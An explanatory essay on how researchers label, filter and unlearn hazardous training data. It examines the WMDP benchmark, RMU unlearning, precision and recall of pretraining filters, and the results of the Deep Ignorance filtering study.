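# Labeling training data as safety-relevant or capability-relevant

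## What a safety label on training data is for

Training data is the text from which an AI language model learns. AI safety researchers often begin by labeling it. They separate examples that bear on safety, such as instructions for culturing a pathogen or a polite refusal to give them, from those that bear on ordinary capability, such as grammar, arithmetic or cell biology. They then handle each example according to its label.

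Some documents are hard to label. *Evolutionary reversion of live viral vaccines* (Bull, 2015) reviews vaccines that contain a living but weakened virus. Such a virus can evolve back toward causing severe disease, and Bull asks which newer designs, made possible by genome synthesis, would stay weak. The paper is meant to make vaccines safer, but it also discusses how a weak virus becomes dangerous. It is therefore unclear whether it counts as safety data and, if it does, whether a developer should include it in a model's training data or keep it out.

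People who work on biosecurity have reason to hesitate over material like this, which is usually called dual-use because it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five tiers of restriction for data about pathogens. The second-highest tier holds data from which an AI system could learn what makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity. They mostly have laboratory data in mind, not review articles, and they would lift the restrictions for any pathogen behind a serious ongoing outbreak. With that exception, they concede that responders may need the restricted data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary on the tiers, notes that Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates with early data on how the coronavirus binds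 to human cells, which the tiers might have restricted.

### Where the label enters

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When a prediction is poor, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network, to make the correct token a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as answers to imitate or answers that human raters have scored. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that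 most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers have mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning.

Neither stage requires anyone to say what a document is for. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) observes that training data rarely comes with capability labels. For example, a textbook passage may contain definitions, derivations and worked examples without posing a task. Safety labels are also rare, so anyone who wants them has to add them. There are four common reasons to do so.

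Developers can use the label before training to filter data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as removing data from the pretraining corpus if that data improves undesired capabilities later on. Nobody knows in advance which data will do this, so in practice developers decide from what the data contains or where it came from. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for such models. Several leading developers of general-purpose models also report filtering their pretraining data.

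Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. A researcher picks a forget set of examples whose influence should be removed and a retain set whose influence should stay, then changes the model's parameters to worsen performance on the forget set while protecting it on the retain set. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) mention two approaches in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the forget-set text becomes less probable. Other methods find where in the network the knowledge is stored, then disturb or retrain that part. With either approach, putting a useful paper in the forget set directly damages what the model learned from it.

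Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model did. Researchers can apply it to examples already labeled unsafe, to estimate which mattered most, or use it to label examples that looked unremarkable but turn out to have had a large effect.

Localization means trying to find the part of a model that carries a behavior or body of knowledge, or creating such a part during training. The search usually needs two contrasting sets of examples, and it will pick up any consistent difference between them. If the harmful prompts all concern chemistry and the harmless ones all concern cooking, a researcher may find the model's representation of chemistry and mistake it for its representation of harm. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searches a model for features tied to refusal and has researchers re-examine by hand every feature that turns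 out to matter.

### Two opposite things under one name

In this literature, "safety data" can mean either hazardous data or protective data. Hazardous data consists of training examples that people suspect of giving a model dangerous knowledge or bad behavior, which makes it a candidate for removal. Protective data consists of examples meant to make a model behave safely, such as refusals of harmful requests, and developers add it on purpose.

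*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in the protective sense, starting from the observation that a model's safe behavior can fade when later training contains little or no safety data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) covers the other kind of data. Its researchers pretrained models without documents on biology relevant to weapons, and found that those models knew less of it and were slow to learn it later. Reducing safety-relevant data can make a model less safe in the first case and safer in the second because the missing data is different.

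The two kinds of data are easy to confuse because they can look alike. A training example of a refusal usually contains the dangerous request. Zhao and colleagues go further and train on documents that lay out the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences of answering. For a prompt that tries to steal someone's login details, the document explains the harm to privacy and steers toward legitimate account recovery. A crude filter for text about credential theft could easily remove that document, even though it teaches the model not to help with the theft.

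Bull's paper discusses the safety of vaccines and contains no example of how an AI model should answer anyone, so it is not protective data in this sense. That makes it either hazardous or ordinary biology.

### Four ways to assign the label

The choice between those two depends on the method of labeling.

Training data can be labeled by topic. O'Brien and colleagues began with a forget set of 24,453 papers on subjects close to bioweapons and a retain set of 66,360 papers on general biology. The forget set is a fairly harmless proxy for the knowledge that would help an attacker. From these papers the team derived a list of suspicious terms, and any document containing two or more of them was either removed or reviewed further. The list includes "viral evolution" and "inactivated vaccine", so a review of how vaccine viruses evolve would probably be flagged.

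Judged harm is a different test, based on what a reader could do with the text. Chen and colleagues had a classifier score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bull's abstract contains no recipe and expresses explicit concern about virulence, so a judge might well pass it, though a judge with stricter instructions might not. Bengio and colleagues point out that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context, and the context includes the question put to the judge. *SafeRI* (2026) shows how much the question matters, because it relabeled an existing dataset of prompts and responses for a new purpose without adding source examples. It assessed each prompt together with its response, then marked the point at which a response turned from safe to unsafe.

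A faster method is to give every example the label of the dataset it came from, which avoids reading examples one by one. For part of its material, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* counts prompts from MaliciousInstruct and Do-Not-Answer as harmful, and prompts from the general instruction datasets Dolly and FLAN as harmless. A source label can contradict a topic label. For example, the filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed a FLAN item that asks for a summary of a news article about Ebola and other deadly viruses. The source label is probably the better one there, since the article is ordinary journalism. Source helps little with a paper like Bull's, because O'Brien and colleagues' forget set and their general-biology retain set both came from PubMed, the biomedical database.

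The remaining option is to label a document by its measured effect on the model rather than by its appearance. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a data attribution method, reports a fine-tuning example in which the user wraps a request for a discriminatory monologue in a story about an alternate reality. The assistant reasons about safety, adds a disclaimer and then complies. Two attribution methods independently ranked this example as the most influential for many queries, while a text similarity search did not find it. Labels based on measured effect come closest to what filtering is supposed to achieve, but they are only as good as the estimates behind them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single approach to attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports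 their claim. Measuring effects also does not suit every document, because one vaccine review among hundreds of millions of web pages probably has no detectable effect, even if a thousand such reviews together would.

So Bull's paper is plausibly hazardous by topic, plausibly harmless by judgment, undecided by source and unmeasurable by effect.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

A pretraining corpus is too large for any team to read by hand, so the label usually comes from a classifier, a program that scores how strongly a document seems to belong to the target class. The team then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document counts as hazardous.

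Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are hazardous, and the classifier flags 100 documents, 45 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, which here is 45 out of 100, or 45%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags, which is 45 out of 50, or 90%. If the developer deletes every flagged document, the data loses 55 harmless documents and still contains 5 hazardous ones.

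Accuracy is a poor guide here. This classifier sorts 940 of the 1,000 documents correctly (94%), but one that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With invented but typical numbers for the same 1,000 documents:

| Threshold | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Harmless documents lost | Hazardous documents missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
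| High | 40 | 32 | 8 | 18 | 80% | 64% |
| Middle | 100 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 45% | 90% |
| Low | 250 | 49 | 201 | 1 | 20% | 98% |

As the threshold drops, the number of harmless documents removed for each additional hazardous one rises steeply. Going from the middle threshold to the low one removes 4 more hazardous documents and 146 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the documents contain and what the label is for. A developer who fears that a few pages could help someone build a weapon may accept it. A researcher doing localization probably should not, because a "hazardous" set that is four-fifths harmless gives an unclear contrast.

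People who build real filters face the same choice. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, and set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 5% of the documents in the last part of pretraining, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5. Their list of suspicious terms, used alone on a labeled test set, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%.

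Precision also depends on how rare the target is, so figures from small test sets can be misleading. Suppose the classifier from the middle row is run on a million documents, of which only 1,000 are hazardous, and its error rates stay the same. It still catches 900 of the hazardous documents, so recall stays at 90%. But it also flags 5.8% of the harmless documents, or about 58,000, so precision falls to roughly 1.5%. Developers may discover such mistakes late. Casper and colleagues note that poor data curation may only become apparent at the end of a long training run, when the remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch.

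Another difficulty with recall is that computing it requires knowing how many hazardous documents there are. In the toy case we assumed there were 50. Nobody knows the number for a corpus of several hundred million documents, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' performance on the actual training data because labeling enough of it was too hard. Researchers instead estimate both figures on a smaller set that people or other models have already labeled. Whoever labels that set has to decide whether a paper like Bull's counts as hazardous, which assumes that there is a line between hazardous documents and the rest.

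## Choosing what a model should forget and what it should keep

Researchers who study unlearning often use someone else's division between what a model should forget and what it should keep. For dangerous knowledge, a common choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It includes test questions that measure what a model knows, and text already sorted into forget sets and retain sets. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, and found that 31% tested their methods on WMDP or on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

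### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology and the rest on cybersecurity and chemistry.

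A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that lies close to those facts. They distinguish three levels of hazard. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in the model. The questions test the middle level, which includes expert virology such as methods for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. A recipe for smallpox would belong to the highest level, and the team removed anything that sensitive. They hoped that a model that forgets the middle level would also lose much of the highest, because middle-level knowledge is often a precursor to or component of the most dangerous knowledge.

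Deciding what belongs in the middle level took judgment. The questions mostly cover offensive knowledge, since a model that forgot biosafety protocols would be less useful to careful people. But 228 of the biology questions are about viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but argue that wide public access to this information has little value and could do harm. A gene therapist might classify these questions differently. The team also wrote chemistry questions but did not attempt unlearning for them, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

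### How the team sorted the papers

The biology forget set contains the PubMed papers that the question writers used. For the retain set, the team sampled papers across general biology, excluding the forget papers and any paper that matched keywords from the topics of the biosecurity questions. O'Brien and colleagues later built their filter from these two sets.

The keyword step removes borderline papers. For example, if no question writer used Bull's review of live vaccines, it would be missing from the forget set, and if it contained an excluded keyword, it would be missing from the retain set too. Li and colleagues did not publish the keywords, so nobody outside the team can check. This leaves a gap between the forget set, whose papers are close to the questions, and the retain set, whose papers were chosen for being far from them. A classifier tested on these two sets has an easier task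 than a real filter, which must also classify the documents in the gap.

O'Brien and colleagues' list of suspicious terms had a precision of 58% on test documents built from the WMDP collections, and 44% once they added ordinary web documents. Part of that drop is an artifact, because they added only documents that the list had already flagged. Still, the 58% figure would have been a poor guide to how the list performs on the web.

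For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "firewall bypass", had a language model score each passage from 0 to 10, and kept passages that scored 9 or higher. To score well, a passage had to contain enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack. A passage that only discussed hacking was supposed to score low. A biology paper, however, entered the forget set because somebody had written a question from it, whether or not it contained usable instructions. So "forget set" means text judged harmful in the cybersecurity half of the benchmark, but text on a sensitive topic in the biology half.

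### How RMU turns the label into a training objective

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. RMU changes the model's parameters so that the activations at one chosen layer become useless on forget text and stay the same on retain text.

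Training always minimizes some quantity, called the loss. RMU's loss has two terms:

- forget loss = average over the tokens of the forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
- retain loss = average over the tokens of the retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²
- total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

Here h(t) stands for the activations of the model under training for token t, and h₀(t) for those of the frozen original model. The double bars with the square mean squared distance. The vector u points in a random direction, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The forget term therefore moves the activations of every forget token toward the same meaningless point, and the later layers can no longer extract useful information from them. The retain term penalizes any movement away from the original activations, and α sets the weight of this penalty.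 For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, the researchers worked at layer 7 with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

An earlier version of RMU pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. The team later found that the direction did not matter and that the effect came from making the activations large. So nothing in the loss refers to danger, and RMU would disrupt the model's activations on harmless text, such as sonnets, just as readily if that text were in the forget set.

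The formula also shows what happens when the two sets overlap. Suppose the same passage appears in both with equal weight. For each of its tokens, the total loss is smallest when

h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α).

With α = 1,200, the activations move only 1/1,201 of the way toward the scrambled target, and the model forgets almost nothing. Real forget and retain sets do not share passages, but similar passages produce similar activations, so a retain set close to the forget set should also hinder forgetting, though less strongly.

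Li and colleagues found that the unlearning method RMU performed better when the retain text differed in kind from the forget text, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of their biology retain papers.

RMU did well on the main measures. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But MMLU accuracy fell further in related subjects, from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology and from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, so the model had lost introductory virology altogether. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because Wikitext doesn't show which virology knowledge RMU should keep. They urge others to try the biology papers instead.

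The loss of virology counts against RMU only if virology is labeled as knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues label MMLU's virology questions that way, but O'Brien and colleagues leave them out of their test of harmless biology because they overlap too much with WMDP. Without those questions, RMU would look considerably more precise, even though the model would be the same. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of unlearning as removing what the forget set demonstrates while leaving performance on unrelated tasks unaffected. Introductory virology is harmless but related to the forget set, so the definition leaves open whether a model should forget it.

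### What a multiple-choice score measures

The test questions are also labels. Researchers who use WMDP treat a correct answer as a sign of hazardous knowledge and a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks it, but either inference can be wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When they showed three language models only the answer options, the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on the same 405 questions, about a third of the test. A high score therefore partly measures test-taking skill.

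When the team dropped those 405 questions, the apparent benefit of their strictest filter shrank. The filtered model scored 12.9 percentage points below an unfiltered one on the full test, but 8.5 points below it on the remaining 868 questions. The stricter of two filters reduced hazardous knowledge more on the full test, while the milder one reduced it more on the shorter test. The difference on the shorter test amounts to seven questions, so it is probably noise, but reporting only the full test would have made the stricter filter look better.

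The 46% figure means that a person who knew no virology could beat the RMU-unlearned model, which scored 31%, by picking long answers. The model's low score therefore suggests that RMU removed facts and also left the model unable to process the text of the questions and options properly. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants the model to be useless on the topic, but the score is weak evidence that the model resembles one that never learned the material.

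Thaker and colleagues describe a method called ECO, which trains a classifier to recognize forget questions and then garbles them before the model answers. The classifier seemed to separate WMDP questions from MMLU questions perfectly. But the testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and the MMLU subjects often contained the word "college" while the WMDP subjects did not. Without that line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Thaker and colleagues also trained their own classifier on the WMDP papers. The papers and the WMDP questions are supposed to cover the same knowledge, but this classifier performed at chance on the questions, probably because research articles look so little like exam questions.

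*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) guards against fitting its method to the test by holding out some of the WMDP questions until all settings are fixed. Among settings that achieve at least 90% of the greatest forgetting observed, it picks the one that preserves the most general ability. *EvoMU* (2026) instead uses the WMDP biology questions as the forget set, then measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy on WMDP biology. A model trained this way could score well by forgetting how to answer those questions and little else. Li and colleagues had ruled out training on the questions for their own method because they wanted forgetting to extend from limited samples to a whole body of knowledge.

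### When different sets change the verdict

Thaker and colleagues showed that RMU's measured success was fragile. They took MMLU questions, which a model is supposed to keep answering, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget papers. The original model mostly did slightly better on the edited questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%, to nearly chance. It had apparently learned to fail whenever a question contained vocabulary from the forget set.

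Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended this experiment in *BLUR*, a benchmark designed around overlap between forget and retain material. They drew the inserted terms at random from a list of keywords and compared several methods:

| Method | MMLU accuracy, original questions | MMLU accuracy, one wrong option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 61.0% | 49.7% |
| SCRUB | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 57.8% | 58.5% |

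Of the three methods, RMU preserves general knowledge best on the original questions and worst on the edited ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods make forget-set terms improbable, which helps the model reject an answer option that contains one.

Pairing questions has a similar effect. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and a model must forget some of the authors and remember the rest. Thaker and colleagues asked about a forgotten author and a remembered one in the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. Unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. One trained by preference optimization, which rewards declining to answer about forgotten authors, often refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent, which appeared weaker on separate questions,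 performed about the same when they were paired.

TOFU also shows how much a clean split between what to forget and what to keep can inflate a method's score. Every question or its answer names the author in full, so a filter that refuses whenever it finds a forgotten author's name gets nearly every item right. That filter depends on a list of names, and no such list exists for dangerous biology.

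Hu and colleagues paired WMDP questions with ordinary college questions and measured how much of the original model's answer to the college question remained after unlearning. Pairing the questions lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.10 for SCRUB and from 0.23 to 0.06 for gradient ascent. They report no matching score for the original model on paired prompts, so some of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once. Their argument for testing mixed prompts does not depend on the exact size of the drop, because real questions are often mixed. Their example is someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon, and it is unclear whether a model that has forgotten bioweapons should be able to answer.

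Overlap between topics matters after unlearning as well. Hu and colleagues briefly trained a model on harmless text after it had unlearned the WMDP papers by gradient ascent. Before this training, its answers to forget questions had an overlap of 0.12 with the original model's answers. The overlap rose to 0.15 after training on meaningless filler, to 0.17 after general college biology, and to 0.31 after text loosely related to the forget topic that contained none of the answers. Developers who adapt an unlearned model for, say, a hospital could accidentally undo part of the unlearning.

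The retain set can do the same during unlearning itself. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) replaces Wikitext with web text from the same field as the questions, using biology pages for the biology part and computing pages for the cybersecurity part. On cybersecurity, the retain term abruptly reversed the early progress of an established method called Circuit Breakers. The RMU formula contains the same conflict. Li and colleagues avoided it by choosing a distant retain set, but their model did worse on virology as a result.

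Researchers have not settled on either choice. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the WMDP papers with Wikitext. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) states that WMDP has no appropriate retain data and instead uses questions on language and social science. Neither retain set directly protects the biology closest to the forget set. All these studies report WMDP scores, but their methods have to preserve different material, so differences in scores between studies may reflect the retain sets rather than the methods.

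A forget set can also be wrong because it includes things the model never knew. *Confess What You Know* (2026) considers researchers who lack the original training data and have to reconstruct a forget set by other means. On TOFU, where the correct set of 400 items is known, one reconstruction contained 757 items. Removing the items whose answers the model could not reliably reproduce left 300 and improved the match with the correct set, mostly by raising precision.

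A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), warns that highly separate forget and retain sets make unlearning look more effective than it is, and the experiments with edited and paired questions support this. Some benchmark builders, however, regard a wide gap between the sets as a virtue. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) measured the similarity between its forget questions and the questions about unrelated papers in its retain set. The average closest match was about 0.53 and none reached the cutoff of 0.8, which the paper takes as validation of the dataset. Such a check is useful because duplicates across the two sets would make the results impossible to interpret.

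### Whether a proxy only needs to rank methods

A defender of WMDP can accept most of this. Li and colleagues presented the questions as a proxy and warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety. If the purpose is to compare unlearning methods, the scores only need to rank the methods correctly, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate.

Some evidence supports the proxy. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. Forgetting the milder material therefore carried over to the more dangerous material. The real target may even be easier to isolate than the proxy, because a recipe for a weapon is further from introductory biology than expert virology is. That seems less likely for practical skills such as troubleshooting a failed experiment,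 which attackers and ordinary virologists both need.

The withheld questions test only one method on one model, though, so they cannot show that WMDP ranks methods correctly. Large differences between methods probably persist when the sets change. LLMU, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, left biology accuracy at 59.5% and still cut MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 44.7%. It is hard to imagine a reasonable retain set that would put it ahead. But RMU and gradient ascent switch order on retained knowledge when one wrong option changes, and someone choosing between them would need to know how often users' questions will mix the two kinds of material.

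Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has forgotten a particular chemical synthesis may be able to work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept, a problem that better sets would not solve. A method could then rank first at forgetting the labeled material and still leave the dangerous ability in place. They consider unlearning more promising for privacy, where the target is a specific record rather than a general capability.

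The usual standard for judging unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the forget data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) could apply this standard to small models and simple splits, such as keeping English and forgetting Korean, or keeping addition and subtraction and forgetting multiplication and division. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues offer their filtered models as a testbed for unlearning methods. Comparing an unlearned model with these comes closer to the standard than any multiple-choice score does, but the filter's keyword list came from the WMDP forget papers, so the comparison still depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the literature.

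## From a topic label to a filter for a whole corpus

Unlearning a subject requires labels only for the text used in unlearning, while filtering a pretraining corpus requires a label for every document in it. O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web documents to sort, but their examples of hazardous biology, the WMDP forget papers, were all scientific papers. Their filter also had to detect hazardous biology in news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and exam questions.

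### From papers to terms, and from terms to documents

The team used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the forget papers, choosing terms that would be rare in ordinary text. In a second pass, the team used Llama to check each term individually and keep those relevant to biological risk. The team then compared how often each term occurred in the forget papers and in general biology papers, and kept it if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. A term could therefore stay even if most of its occurrences were in papers labeled harmless. The final list has 6,178 terms.

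A published random sample of 100 terms includes "viral assembly" and "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola. It also includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that biology labs routinely use to copy DNA. Llama was instructed to exclude words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but the sample contains "coronaviruses".

A document went on to the second stage if it contained two or more of these terms. The rule doesn't adjust for length, so a long article is more likely to pass than a short one on the same subject.

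For the second stage, the team fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, as a classifier on 198,184 labeled documents. Scientific papers alone would have prepared it badly for the web, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and popular articles. Each rewrite kept the original paper's label. The team also added about 75,000 web documents that the term list had flagged. The training labels therefore came partly from the WMDP sorting and partly from Llama, which labeled the web documents.

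The threshold was 0.0105, so this stage kept only documents that scored very close to zero. ModernBERT reads at most 8,192 tokens, so the team cut longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This again made long documents more likely to be removed.

The share of documents removed depends heavily on the second stage. "Annealing" is the last part of pretraining, when the team mixed in more scientific and instructional text.

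| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Term list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Term list, then classifier at 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% |
| Term list, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

One filter removes 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, about 34.5 million documents, and the other removes 0.94%, about 3.9 million. The first removes nine times as much as the second, although both are based on the same labeled papers and cover the same subject. In the annealing data, the classifier reversed the term list's flag on nearly half of the flagged documents at the low threshold and on almost four-fifths at the high one. At the low threshold, it kept most of the flags on scientific papers and web pages but reversed most of those on posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

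Even in its most demanding form, the filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train one of the team's models.

### How many of the removed documents were on target

O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter removed from the annealing data. One is a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19. Another is a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave. The filter also removed a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring, and a programmers' discussion about protecting software from reverse engineering.

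A keyword list is bound to make mistakes like these, but the classifier also reviewed these documents and failed to clear them. One likely reason is the low threshold. Another is that Llama was told to label borderline texts as hazardous and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. The team adds that they trained the classifier only on English, which may explain its trouble with translation exercises.

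Other removals are harder to judge. The samples include a review of whether microbes cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a summary of research on rejected lung transplants and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. A reader who wanted to remove only material that could help an attacker would probably keep all four. O'Brien and colleagues, however, consider discussions of drugs and antimicrobial resistance likely to be correct removals. The number of false positives therefore depends on whether the label covers sensitive topics or only information that someone could use to cause harm.

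The team acknowledges that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. The term list's precision of 44% was measured on a labeled test set in which 10,809 of 30,330 documents (36%) were on target. Hazardous biology makes up a far smaller share of the web, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to how high those rates are.

The paper's tables allow a rough estimate for the web itself. Of the web documents that the term list had flagged and Llama then labeled, Llama judged 8,538 to be on target and 66,327 to be harmless:

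8,538 / (8,538 + 66,327) = 11.4%

If those documents are representative, the term list's precision on the web corpus was about 11%, a quarter of the usual figure. Of the 34.5 million documents that the list removed from the pretraining corpus, about 3.9 million would have been on target and more than 30 million harmless. These figures are calculated from the paper's tables, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure them.

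The precision estimate depends on the accuracy of Llama's labels. Llama's instructions favored the hazardous label, so the true precision could be even lower. It could also be higher if Llama missed hazardous documents or the sample contained unusually many harmless ones. As a precaution, the team redacted the categories Llama used, so outsiders cannot check what "on target" meant.

Going by the shares removed, the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 upheld 0.94 of every 8.42 flagged documents, or 11.2%, which matches the estimate. The classifier was trained on Llama's labels, so the match mostly shows that it learned them well and does little to confirm the estimate.

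The harmless documents in the test set were harder for the term list than those on the web. Most were biology papers, rewritten biology papers or web pages that the list had flagged before. The list's recall and precision on the test set imply that it flagged about 69% of these harmless documents, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents on the web. Its precision is still lower on the web because the documents it targets are so rare there, at about 1% if Llama's labels are right.

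### Different filters, similar scores

Removing 30 million harmless documents could hurt a model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, under four combinations of filters. In the table below, the multiple-choice column covers the 868 WMDP biology questions left after the team dropped the easily guessed ones. For the next column, the team never shows the model the options together and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on both. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. "Both stages" means the term list followed by the classifier at 0.0105.

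| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

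Every filter reduced WMDP scores by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the two WMDP columns, the unfiltered model scores 39.7% and the filtered models score between 29.9% and 31.0%. The ranking among filters means little, since the combination that ranks best on multiple choice ranks worst when the answers are scored separately.

The filtered models score at chance in one WMDP column and about 10 points above chance in the other. O'Brien and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that their filters had high recall. That is reasonable for the knowledge WMDP covers, although multiple-choice scores don't rule out some surviving knowledge or tricks that the cleaned test did not eliminate.

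In their project summary, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. Filtering removed close to a tenth of their training documents, and most benchmark scores barely changed. When web text is plentiful, a developer can replace a deleted page about basketball with another one.

But the same table also supports using a more precise filter. If the classifier can return documents to the corpus without raising WMDP scores much, removing those documents achieved little. The most informative comparison would be with the model whose filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The team trained and released this model, but the paper reports no benchmark scores for it. A WMDP average near 30% would mean that most of the other removals were unnecessary. A score closer to the unfiltered model's would mean that many documents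 the classifier rated as probably harmless taught the model hazardous biology, or at least how to answer questions about it.

Where the team used both stages on the annealing data, they replaced the removed documents with others that the term list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This is a sensible way to build a model, and it kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. But the general scores reflect both the filtering and the added harmless science, so we can't tell from them how much deletion alone would have lowered performance.

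Filtering also did not clearly improve general ability, although the average rose from 56.1% to 57.9% in the best case. Nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. But elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered baseline has a LAMBADA score of 51.9%.

### Which biology counted as harmless

The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The word "unrelated" is important because the team tested harmless biology using only MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, which leaves out medical genomics as well as virology.

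This choice is fair if the aim is to remove virology, since a filter can't be expected to both delete a subject and preserve it. But it also excludes from the test the subjects where collateral damage is most likely. A filter that removed all of virology, including everything a vaccine researcher needs, could still get a perfect score.

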